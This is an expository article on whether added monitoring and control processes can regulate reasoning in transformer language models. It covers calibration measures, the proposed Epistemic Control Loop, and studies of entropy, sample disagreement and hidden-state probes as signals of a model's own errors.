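# Whether an added control process can govern reasoning in transformer models

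## What does it mean to regulate a model's reasoning while it runs?

Large language models, almost all of which use a neural network design called the transformer, write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They often reason well, but their wrong answers sound as confident as their right ones. Regulating a model's reasoning while it runs means adding a procedure that works alongside the model as it generates text, without changing the model itself. The procedure estimates how well the reasoning is going and makes the model check, retry, stop or decline to answer when the estimate is low. Much of the vocabulary comes from the psychology of metacognition, the study of how people judge and manage their own thinking.

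A question that spread from the social network Mastodon illustrates the problem. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They have to drive, because the car has to be there. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a typical reply, in which a model answers that it is "definitely faster and more convenient to walk" and gives numbered reasons. Nothing in the wording marks the answer as a guess. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended driving when given a 100-metre version of the question twenty times without further instructions.

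The model could evidently work out the answer, since it corrected itself in 95% of those trials once Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked. But that question gives the answer away, and someone who already knew the answer wrote it. To prevent the error without that help, an added control process would need some sign, before the reply is sent, that this particular reply should be checked.

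### From prompt to answer, one token at a time

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of DEEPSEEK, which reaches a model as D, EEP, SEE and K. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer updates the vector at each position, drawing on the vectors at earlier positions. The vector at a given layer and position is a hidden state. At the top of the stack the model converts the last hidden state, $h_t$, into a probability for each token $w$ in its vocabulary:

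$$p(w \mid x_1,\dots,x_t) = \frac{e^{u_w \cdot h_t}}{\sum_v e^{u_v \cdot h_t}}$$

Here $u_w$ is a vector the model learned for token $w$ in training. A sampling rule picks one token and adds it to the text, and then the model repeats the computation for the next position.

Token entropy, $H = -\sum_w p(w)\log_2 p(w)$, measures how spread out those probabilities are. Two equally likely tokens give 1 bit, and a 97-to-3 split gives about 0.19 bits. Low entropy means that the next word is nearly settled, but the claim can still be false, as when a model puts 97% on "walk" and is wrong about the car.

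A reasoning trace is the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. It helps because each token the model writes becomes input for the tokens after it. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model further trained to write long traces before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and answered 1.

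Jo's car-wash trials show the same mechanism in more detail. The most effective single change was a template from job-interview coaching, called STAR, which made Claude Sonnet 4.5 write down the situation, task, action and result in that order. Correct answers rose from 0 to 17 out of 20. The task line was about getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and about getting the person there in the three failures. When the prompt gave the car's model and its place in the driveway but no template, the model got only 6 out of 20. Because later steps in a trace depend on earlier text, they also build on any false step made early on.

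A model's weights are the billions of numbers set during training, including $u_w$. If the weights are frozen, the same input gives the same next-token probabilities every time. A control process can still change the input text, the rule for picking tokens, the number of attempts, when to stop, and whether the user sees the answer. If it has access to the model's internals, it can also alter hidden states as they pass through the layers, which researchers call steering.

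### Monitoring and control

The standard terms come from research on human memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, split thinking into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which holds a running model of the object level. Information flows up to the meta level through monitoring and back down through control, which starts, continues or ends an activity. Control gives the meta level no information about the object level, so it needs monitoring as a separate component. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for testing AI systems, makes the same distinction, classing confidence estimates and error detection as monitoring and error correction as control.

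Nelson and Narens give the example of a student preparing for an exam. The student judges how well they have learned an item, compares that judgement with the level needed for the exam, and keeps studying until it reaches that level. Replacing the judgement with a confidence score and the required level with a threshold gives about the simplest controller one could build for a language model.

People can badly misjudge what they have learned. In one experiment, students studied each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly, and then recalled 49% of the items. Nelson and Narens still saw a use for introspection. They proposed treating it as an instrument whose distortions can be measured, the way an optics researcher treats a telescope. This approach also suits language models, because a monitoring signal only has to predict errors, whether or not the model "really" has insight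 into itself.

Monitoring and control can each occur without the other. Nelson and Narens illustrate monitoring alone with a time traveller who can observe history but may not change it. Wu and colleagues found something close to this when they gave twelve models 1,145 questions with a hidden impossibility. GLM-5.1's replies pointed out the impossibility and complied anyway on 44.0% of the questions, and pointed it out and refused on 27.1%. (The paper also gives a figure of 86.2% for compliance after recognising the impossibility, but this leaves those refusals out of the denominator. The questions were also ones that a strong model had already failed on, so neither figure estimates how often this happens in ordinary use.) *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version across nine models. Higher self-reported confidence generally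 went with higher accuracy, but low confidence did not reliably lead to more reasoning.

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a benchmark built on Nelson and Narens's scheme, describes control without monitoring as a blanket policy that treats right and wrong outputs the same. Jo's template, which runs on every question whether or not the question needs it, is a benign example. A less benign one appears in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), which tested models of 7 to 15 billion parameters. The models' stated confidence did not reflect their reasoning errors, but they backtracked when the experimenters inserted a low-confidence marker into the text. They did so even after correct steps, which substantially reduced their performance.

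### Putting numbers on doubt

A controller needs a number to act on, and how confident the model's text sounds is a poor source for that number. People have a similar problem when judging their own thinking. According to *Metacognition* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, thoughts that come easily are often correct, but in hurried reasoning that ease creates an illusion of correctness.

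Suppose a model attaches a confidence $c_i$ to each of $n$ answers, and let $y_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its rate of success. Kalai and colleagues use the familiar comparison with a weather forecaster: of the days with a 70% forecast of rain, about 70% should turn out wet. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin $b$ by its share of the answers:

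$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2,$$

so an answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. For both measures lower is better.

Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Its usual measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance level, and 1.0 is perfect separation.

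These measures can disagree about which model is better. Suppose two models each get six of ten answers right. Model A assigns 60% confidence to every answer, while Model B assigns 90% to the six right answers and 80% to the four wrong ones.

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.38 | 0.26 | 1.0 |

Model A has better calibration and a better Brier score, but its confidence is useless to a controller because it doesn't distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Model B is badly overconfident, but a rule that rechecks every answer below 85% confidence would catch all four errors and leave the six right answers alone. Overconfidence of this kind is also easier to fix. Rescaling the scores can fix calibration, but no rescaling that keeps their order will change the AUROC. Real models can closely resemble Model B. On 100 test problems,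 Cao and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.87 and an ECE of 0.41 for the confidence that GPT-OSS reported after answering.

All of the measures have flaws. Putting all of Model B's answers into one wide bin lowers its ECE from 0.38 to 0.26, though the model has not changed. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*, that AUROC partly reflects how good a model is at the task itself, so comparing it across models of unequal ability is risky. AUROC works well enough for testing whether a signal is worth acting on at all. Ordinary hedging does badly on that test. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) scored the unprompted hedges of five open-weight models and got an AUROC of 0.56.

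### Three places to put the regulation

An added control process leaves the model's weights frozen and acts on the running model from outside or on its hidden states. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such process, the Epistemic Control Loop, and describes it as an additional layer, not a new architecture. An added control process may include learned parts. Cao and colleagues fitted a small classifier on 100 problems to decide when Claude Sonnet 4.6 should retry, and their method still counts as an added control process because Sonnet's weights did not change.

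Further training keeps the transformer design but changes the weights, so that the model checks and backtracks in its written output without being prompted, as reasoning models do. A new architecture changes the computation itself. Liu and colleagues' examples include the State Stream Transformer and SAGE-nano, a 4-billion-parameter model with extra components for analysing its own reasoning in reverse.

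Real systems combine training, control processes and new architectures, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. For example, a retry loop around a reasoning model benefits from training that someone else has already done. Training uses most of its compute up front, though longer reasoning traces add compute to each answer, while a control process uses compute for checks and retries every time it runs. A new architecture usually requires training a model from scratch.

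Other text in the prompt can also weaken a control process that consists only of prompt instructions. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) repeated the car-wash test on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The STAR template on its own produced 100 correct answers in 100 trials. The same template produced 0 correct answers in 20 trials inside one version of a production prompt and 6 in 20 inside another.

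### What would count as success

A control process should reduce errors more than the same amount of computing allocated at random, because extra attempts often help however they are allocated. Cao and colleagues tested this on 100 questions with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A single attempt got 44.0% right, retries guided by the model's confidence got 47.0%, and the same average number of retries assigned at random got 45.7%. The 95% interval around the guided result runs from 37% to 57%, so the test cannot show whether the confidence signal helped more than simply trying again. More computing does not always help. In Jo's trials, telling the model to act as an expert adviser raised the median response time from 4.6 to 7.6 seconds and produced no correct answers. Adding the template produced 17 correct answers and took another 0.3 seconds.

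Doubt should also appear where it is due. Sadi and colleagues use two terms for this: coverage is the share of questions a model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among the answers it gives. One needs both, since a model can push its selective risk down by declining anything difficult. Ordinary grading hides the trade, because "I don't know" earns the same zero as a wrong answer, and a guess can only gain. Kalai and colleagues propose to announce a confidence target $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

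$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. At a target of 90% an error costs nine points, so a model that is 80% likely to be right would lose a point on average by answering, and should abstain.

The last requirement is that the process do little harm to answers that were already right. Average accuracy does not show this harm. Wu and colleagues split the change in accuracy into the fraction of items that an intervention rescues, $R$, and the fraction it spoils, $Q$, so the gain is $R - Q$. A five-point gain may mean that 5% of the answers improved and none got worse, or that 20% improved and 15% got worse, which would matter to users who had been getting right answers. Cao and colleagues' controller shows a mild form of the problem. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% where Sonnet 4.6 had low confidence in its first attempt, but slipped from 67% to 64% where its confidence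 was high.

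## What does the proposal for an Epistemic Control Loop claim?

Rosenbacke and colleagues, who work mainly in medicine, economics and public health, published *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* in April 2026 as the first of five planned papers. They argue that fluent text is not evidence of sound reasoning, and that larger models will not necessarily reason more stably. They propose the Epistemic Control Loop, a layer that reads signals the model already produces and changes how it generates text when those signals indicate a problem. They compare it to PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which made the web usable without adding content to it. The comparison is generous, because PageRank was a working algorithm and the Epistemic Control Loop is still only a description of what an algorithm should do.

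### The four components

The loop starts with an epistemic state, a rough label for how the model is producing its current text, such as recalling a well-known fact or extrapolating. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest four indicators: how steadily the hidden states move from token to token, how far repeated samples agree, whether there is conflict among the attention heads (parts of a layer that each pick out which earlier tokens to draw on), and changes in how the model's activations vary together. They treat each reading as meaningful only in comparison with readings from nearby steps. The label informs the rest of the loop but doesn't trigger anything by itself.

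The loop is also meant to be middleware that companies can run across many different models. But a company that rents a model over the internet usually sees only its text and perhaps some token probabilities. Of the four indicators listed, it could then use only agreement between samples, and every extra sample costs money.

The instability signal combines the same cues into a measure of what the paper calls epistemic stress. The signal should rise when samples disagree or hidden states drift, ideally before a wrong statement appears in the text, and the loop intervenes when it is high. The paper gives no formula for combining the cues and no threshold for intervening.

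Through regulated actuation, the loop intervenes when stress is high. It can make sampling less random, trigger a verification step, go back to earlier steps, or use more compute. The last three are ways of checking, but less random sampling only makes the model pick its most probable token more often. If that token is wrong, the model will be wrong more consistently. Repeated samples will also agree more, so measured stress will fall even though the answer is no better. To avoid this false signal, an implementation would have to measure stress at a fixed sampling setting.

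Epistemic memory keeps a short record of conclusions the model reached under low stress. It compares each new conclusion with that record and flags any reversal that the conversation doesn't justify.

### One medical question in the loop

Suppose a doctor asks a model for the dose of enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner, for an 80-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg and has a clot in a leg vein. A usual dose is 60 mg twice a day, but only once a day if her kidneys are severely impaired. The doctor has not mentioned her kidneys.

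The controller draws five samples. The dose is 60 mg twice a day in three of them, 60 mg once a day in one because of her age, and 90 mg once a day in the other. The hidden states also shift more around the dose than they did around the name of the drug. The loop labels the passage about the dose as extrapolation, and the stress reading crosses the threshold. Generation pauses while the model lists what the dose depends on. The list includes kidney function, so the model's output requests the test result before it recommends anything. Liu and colleagues include missing patient information among the cases where a clinical system should say "I don't know". Memory then records that the dose depends on kidney function. If the model later drafts a discharge letter with the twice-daily dose and no test result, the loop flags the conflict.

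The loop could also fail to flag the same question. Twice a day is the textbook answer, so all five samples might give it, with steady hidden states. The loop measures how undecided the model is, and a model that never considers the kidneys may not be undecided. Memory would then make things worse by recording the twice-daily dose as a low-stress conclusion. When the doctor mentions a poor kidney result an hour later, the model should change its answer, but Rosenbacke and colleagues do not give the loop a way to recognise that this reversal is justified.

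### What the authors concede, and the missing fifth paper

The authors acknowledge most of this. They call the instability signal a promising hypothesis and accept that its link with false statements may be weak or inconsistent. A small change of wording, or an input unlike anything in the training data, can shift a model's activations a lot without making the model any less certain. The authors say they are not machine-learning modellers, and they report no experiment.

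Rosenbacke and colleagues also use "control loop" in a functional sense. In engineering, a control loop has a target value, a measurement, and a known relation between the action and the measurement. Engineers can sometimes use these to prove that the system will settle. Rosenbacke and colleagues don't promise such stability, and their description doesn't rule out a loop in which checks raise the stress reading and so trigger more checks.

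The series leaves the technical detail to Part V, *Epistemic Control Loops in Large Language Models*. The first paper refers readers to it for candidate implementations and cites it as a 2026 preprint. But Part V had not appeared by early December 2026, and the other papers in the series describe it as under development.

Those other papers deal with the human side. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2025) describes how people and models can both mistake a description for reality, intuition for reasoning, and agreement for correctness. The third part, *Governing Reflective Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), proposes a dialogue in which the user sketches an idea, tries to falsify it and revises it with the model's help. *From Consumption to Reflection* (2026) turns this into a workflow with checkpoints and a record of assumptions.

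The first and third parts of the series are not quite consistent. The first says that human governance is not enough and that the model needs its own regulator. The third says that stable reasoning can only come from governing the interaction between person and model, and it dismisses ever more complex mechanisms inside the machine. One can want both kinds of governance, but if the third part is right, the Epistemic Control Loop could not make a model's reasoning stable when nobody is supervising it.

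### Do transformers lack any way to track their own reasoning?

Rosenbacke and colleagues base their case for the loop on the premise that transformers "do not monitor how they form conclusions". They accept that models contain informative signals but say that models do not respond to them. Experiments published in 2026 make that claim hard to defend.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and later asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o got 63.7% right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its confidence in the first round predicted when it would abstain in the second far better than the question's difficulty or wording did.

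To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers steered the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when steered towards high confidence. The researchers found the steering direction by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred a real option to abstaining with questions on which that preference was weak, so some of this large effect may come from directly making the abstain option more or less likely.

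GPT-4o also used its confidence poorly. Compared with answering everything, it gave up 34 percentage points of right answers to avoid 23 points of wrong ones. Yet its token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90. If that held on the test questions, a rule that answered the same share of them, choosing those with the highest confidence, would have got at least about 80% of its answers right, however the scores were distributed. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4o, because the prompt falsely warned it that some questions might have no correct option. The experiment therefore counts against the premise but gives a decent argument for an outside controller.

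Other researchers have tested whether models can regulate their internal activity on request. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, concluded that they can, to a degree. They used neurofeedback, a method from neuroscience in which a subject sees scores computed from its own brain activity and tries to change them. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) found that part of the apparent control is pattern matching, since a model that writes freely can learn which kinds of sentence score well. When ten models had to repeat a fixed sentence, three still showed control, and the effects were small.

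None of this shows a model following its own reasoning through a long derivation, since GPT-4o's answers in the abstention test were single digits. A weaker premise still holds, that models can monitor themselves but have little control over what they do. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) and *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) both find that models are poor at regulating their own behaviour. This is enough to motivate an added control process, but it leaves open whether training could fix the same fault.

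### Similar proposals

*Epi-Logic* (2026) describes the most similar concept. One layer carries out a task under a working set of assumptions, while a separate monitor checks whether those assumptions still hold. The monitor combines several measures into a score, responds in graduated steps, can veto an action, and logs every intervention. In the dosing example, the monitor might catch the missing kidney result even if the model showed no sign of uncertainty, provided someone had written that check beforehand.

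*Heaviside Continuity of Rolling Coefficients for Eliminating Epistemic Entropy* (2026) also relies on outside checks, and it includes experiments. Its wrapper, HCRC, multiplies a confidence score by a verification score and lets a step through only if the product reaches a threshold. In tests on thirteen models, the share of work wrongly declared complete fell from 4–7% to 0–3% on the more capable ones. The paper also proves that no step passes while a check is failing, as long as the checkers are sound. This guarantee is useful for software, which can be tested, but much less so for a medical judgement that can't be reliably checked.

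*Explicit Cognitive Allocation* (Manzanilla-Granados, Navarrete-Cazales and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting every inquiry, whether or not any doubt has arisen, into stages for framing the question, finding established knowledge, listing possible methods and writing a synthesis. On agricultural prompts, this scheme gave more consistent and better-structured results than an ordinary model, but the reported measures cover the form of the reasoning, not whether the answers were right.

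Working systems have also started to appear, including *SOMA* (2026), in which fast models monitor a reasoning model and intervene as it writes. In *Frictive Policy Optimization for LLMs*, Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy (2026) instead train the model itself to decide when to clarify, verify or refuse.

### Four claims that experiments can test

Researchers cannot run the Epistemic Control Loop without Part V, but the idea depends on four claims that they can test on any system of this kind. Each claim could fail even if the ones before it hold.

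1. The signals exist. Readings from a frozen model predict its errors on new questions and new kinds of task, and do not merely react to changes of wording.
2. The model or controller can act on them. The signal arrives before the answer is final, and checks that it triggers do better than the same number of checks at random.
3. Acting helps more than it harms. The share of answers rescued, $R$, exceeds the share spoiled, $Q$.
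4. The gain lasts. It survives over long conversations and tasks with many steps.

The third claim is harder to meet than it looks, and it gets harder as models improve. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy before any intervention. Suppose the controller flags a share $h$ of the wrong answers and a share $f$ of the right ones, and that a retry fixes a share $\rho$ of the flagged wrong answers and spoils a share $\sigma$ of the flagged right ones. The change in accuracy, $R - Q$, is

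$$(1-a)\,h\,\rho - a\,f\,\sigma,$$

which is positive only when

$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\rho}.$$

Suppose a signal flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, a ratio of 3, and a retry corrects a quarter of the flagged wrong answers but spoils a quarter of the flagged right ones. If the model is right 60% of the time, the break-even ratio is 1.5, and the controller raises accuracy by three percentage points. If the model is right 90% of the time, the break-even ratio is 9, and the same controller lowers accuracy by three points. A much lower ratio would be enough if the retry rarely spoiled right answers, so the quality of the retry matters as much as the quality of the signal.

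Long tasks make this harder because false alarms accumulate. If a controller wrongly interrupts 5% of sound steps and the false alarms are independent, it will interrupt a hundred-step task in which every step is sound at least once in more than 99% of runs. Each interruption uses extra compute and may lead the model to abandon a correct line of reasoning.

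## Do transformer models carry signals of their own errors?

A control process can act on a model's uncertainty only if it can measure it. Researchers have looked for signs of uncertainty in the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens, in the disagreement between several answers to the same question, and in the hidden states that produce a single answer. Signals from each source usually predict errors better than chance, but seldom well enough to rely on alone.

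### Next-token probabilities

The cheapest signals come from the probabilities of a single run. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, combine two quantities at every token. One is token entropy, $H_t$. The other, $D_t$, is how far the model's expectations have moved since the previous token. For this they use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions with their average, $m$:

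$$D_t = \tfrac12\sum_w p_t(w)\ln\frac{p_t(w)}{m(w)} + \tfrac12\sum_w p_{t-1}(w)\ln\frac{p_{t-1}(w)}{m(w)}$$

$D_t$ is 0 when the two distributions are identical and has a maximum of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, when they have no token in common. The instability at each token is $I_t = D_t + H_t$, and the score for a whole trace is its highest value, $S = \max_t I_t$. Suppose a model is sure of one word and at the next token splits its probability evenly between two other words. The distributions have no token in common, so $D_t$ is 0.69. With natural logarithms the entropy $H_t$ is also 0.69, so $I_t$ is 1.39.

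On 300 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, $S$ predicted the wrong answers of two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.74. The models solved between 9% and 43% of the problems. For six models of up to 8 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.64 to 0.71 on the full GSM8K test set and 0.57 to 0.68 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages.

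Nearly all of this comes from the entropy. For Llama 3.2 1B, the highest entropy in the trace gave an AUROC of 0.650 by itself, against 0.657 for the combined score and 0.511 for the shift alone. Chen and colleagues suspect that they lost detail in the shift by recording only the 50 most likely tokens. A simpler explanation may be that neighbouring positions normally call for different words. After "New", a model may put most of its probability on "York", and after "York" on other words, so $D_t$ will often be near its ceiling even in sound text.

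Accuracy also varied with when instability peaked. In 100 traces from Llama 3.2 1B, the model was right 46% of the time when the peak came in the first quarter of the trace, and 14% of the time when it came in the second half. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to the room left for recovery. After an early peak, the model can still settle on a sound approach and build the later steps on it. When instability peaks near the end, the model has only a few tokens in which to correct a value and everything that depends on it. Some early peaks may have been harmless, because there are many good ways to begin a solution, even when only one final number is correct.

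The late group had only 14 traces, two of them correct. Chen and colleagues stopped generation at 128 tokens in their main runs, and if they did so here, some late peaks may belong to solutions that were cut off. A check on only the first 50 tokens is somewhat reassuring, because the model was right 54% of the time when the peak came in the first quarter of that window and 28% when it came in the second half.

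A controller can't use the relative position of the peak while the model is writing, because that position depends on the trace's final length and on whether a higher peak comes later. It can use the highest instability in the first 50 tokens, but this predicted errors on the full GSM8K set only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.65.

### Disagreement between samples

Token entropy also reacts to differences in wording that have nothing to do with the facts. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model may waver between "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" without any doubt about the city. Semantic entropy avoids this by comparing meanings. The model answers the same question several times with some randomness, and a second model, trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, groups the answers that mean the same thing. The entropy is then

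$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c),$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Six answers of Canberra, three of Sydney and one of Melbourne give 1.30 bits, while ten different phrasings of Canberra give 0. This version, which just counts answers, is called discrete semantic entropy. The full version also takes account of each answer's token probabilities.

*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested semantic entropy and token entropy on Llama 2 (7B and 13B) and Mistral 7B, drawing ten answers per question. Averaged over four question sets, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77, against 0.62 to 0.66 for length-adjusted token entropy. The gap was widest on biomedical questions, where Llama 2 7B scored 0.84 with semantic entropy and 0.47, slightly below chance, with token entropy. A simpler version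 of semantic entropy, which only counts how many answers share each meaning, did about as well as the full version and needs only the model's text.

Wang and colleagues' own method replaces the second model with hidden states. They take one vector per answer, from the model's middle layer at the last token, and stack the ten vectors into a matrix. If the matrix has singular values $\sigma_i$ (its strengths along independent directions) and $p_i = \sigma_i/\sum_j\sigma_j$, its effective rank is

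$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr).$$

This is roughly the number of different meanings among the ten answers. It equals 1 when all the vectors point the same way, and 10 when they have equal length and are all at right angles to each other. The method beat semantic entropy on average, but by less than 0.01.

Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as generating one. The extra compute is tolerable for a one-line answer but large for a long reasoning trace. If the controller compares only final answers, the result also comes too late to guide the trace.

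### Attention and hidden states

Internal signals require only the run that produces the answer. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) uses the weights that each attention head puts on earlier tokens. If a head spreads weights $P$ over $T$ tokens, its divergence from an even spread is $\ln T - H(P)$, where $H$ is entropy. This is 0 for a head that attends to every token equally and $\ln T$ for one that attends to a single token. van Dijk averages this divergence over the answer for each head and trains a probe on the averages to predict whether the answer is right.

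The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.95 across four datasets and three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. With Mistral 7B on HotpotQA, it scored 0.78, compared with 0.70 for semantic entropy. The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from labelled answers to the same kind of question, while semantic entropy needs no labels. Van Dijk also took the semantic entropy score from another paper instead of rerunning the method.

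Wrong answers had more moments of extremely concentrated attention than right ones, although one might expect doubt to scatter attention. Part of the signal also exists before the model has answered. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, attention within the prompt alone gave an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.87 for attention during the answer. The probe may therefore detect how hard the question is as well as whether the answer is wrong. A controller can use difficulty to decide which questions should get more computation, but not to distinguish a good attempt at a hard question from a bad one.

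Controlling a long reasoning trace requires a score that updates as the model writes. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) treats each sentence as a step and averages its hidden states, giving later tokens more weight. One probe estimates whether the step introduces an error. A second probe combines that estimate with the averaged hidden states to predict whether the reasoning so far depends on an error. Claude 4.5 labelled the steps, and human experts reviewed a sample of the labels.

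At the last step, the running judgement predicted a wrong outcome with an AUROC of 0.73 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.81 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.92 for an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on output from DeepSeek-R1. In the example traces, the score rose quickly after a wrong step but fell only after several sound ones. A controller that reacted only to the level of the score could therefore keep interrupting a model that had already corrected itself.

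With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the probe for single steps caught about a third of the errors in the first third of Llama's traces and more than 80% in the last third. Early errors are the most useful ones for a controller to catch. The probe separated incorrect steps from correct ones better early on, with an AUROC of about 0.89 against 0.82 near the end, so a lower threshold at the start should catch more of these errors, though it would also raise more false alarms.

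### The newline after an answer

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed study of how a model judges its own answers. It uses a distinction from decision neuroscience between first-order and second-order confidence. First-order confidence comes from the same signal that made the choice, which in a language model means the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If the model always picks the most probable token, this confidence may be low, but it can't indicate that another answer is better than the chosen one. Second-order confidence comes from a partly separate evaluation of the finished answer, which can show that the answer was wrong. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to how people can fail to recall a fact and still recognise that the answer they came up with is wrong.

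The researchers asked Gemma 3 27B 7,227 TriviaQA questions, requesting a short answer, without reasoning, and a confidence rating. A new prompt then gave the model the question and its answer, followed by a newline and a request to judge whether the answer was correct. Finally, they asked the model again for the correct answer. They focused on the hidden state at the newline, which can reflect the question and the answer but not the request to judge, because that request comes later.

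Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% after revision. Random sampling can't explain the rise, because the model always picked its most probable token. But the last prompt no longer forbade reasoning, and the second answers often included it, so part of the gain may come from the extra written reasoning.

When judging its own answers, Gemma accepted 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones. It accepted fewer of the wrong answers written by GPT-4o: 31% of the plausible ones and 2% of those unrelated to the question. A controller using Gemma's judgments of its own answers would raise few false alarms, since roughly five in six of the answers Gemma rejected were wrong, but it would miss about two thirds of the errors. Gemma rejected wrong answers about 15 times as often as right ones. At this accuracy, a ratio of about 3 is enough to break even if retrying rejected answers fixes wrong ones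 at the same rate as it spoils right ones.

Kumaran and colleagues tried to predict these verdicts to find out what drove them. Token probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.67, and adding stated confidence raised it to 0.83. A probe on the newline vector reached 0.99. Among wrong answers alone, token probabilities had almost no predictive value, while the probe still scored 0.96. This is good evidence that the model evaluates an answer after writing it, in a way that its token probabilities don't capture.

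The 0.99, however, is for predicting Gemma's verdict, and Gemma's verdict on its own errors was usually wrong. Token probabilities predicted whether the answer was right slightly better (0.76) than stated confidence did (0.74). A controller that already has the token probabilities might therefore gain less from the second-order signal than the 0.99 suggests.

The researchers then used patching to test whether the model relies on the newline vector. They replaced the input vectors for the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which removed Gemma's information about what it had answered. They then restored the original hidden state at one position and one layer at a time. They measured the effect with $d'$, which is 0 when a model endorses right and wrong answers equally often. Replacing the input vectors lowered $d'$ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the newline vector at layer 30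 raised it to 0.89, recovering about three quarters of the loss. Restoring the hidden state at the token after the newline had no effect, although a probe could read the verdict there too, so a probe can evidently find information that the model doesn't use in its decision.

Removing the newline vector alone had no effect. Removing the last token of the answer lowered $d'$ substantially in the earlier layers, and removing both lowered it further. At layer 27, $d'$ was 0.82 without the answer token and 0.31 without either. The two positions therefore seem to hold overlapping information. The patching result is open to doubt because restoring the newline vector may also restore information about what the answer was, in which case some of the error detection could happen in later layers.

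A controller would also benefit from a signal that predicts whether a retry will work. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. Neither its stated confidence nor the strength of its verdict predicted which ones. The newline probe did, with an AUROC of 0.614. Kumaran and colleagues take this as a sign that the model encodes whether it has the knowledge to fix an error. They may be right, but the signal is far too weak to decide which answers to retry.

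The probe scored higher in other tests, on easier versions of the problem. It scored 0.86 on MNLI, a task in which the model labels how two sentences relate, but there are only three labels, so a model that rejects one has two left. It scored 0.81 to 0.86 when Gemma was correcting GPT-4o's wrong answers, but Gemma had already got most of those questions right on its own. It scored 0.68 when Qwen2.5 7B was revising its own TriviaQA answers.

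### Errors without any sign of doubt

As in the dosing example, a model can consistently give the same wrong answer, and then neither entropy nor sample disagreement will reveal the error. Drawing more samples does not help, because it only provides a more precise estimate of how the model tends to answer.

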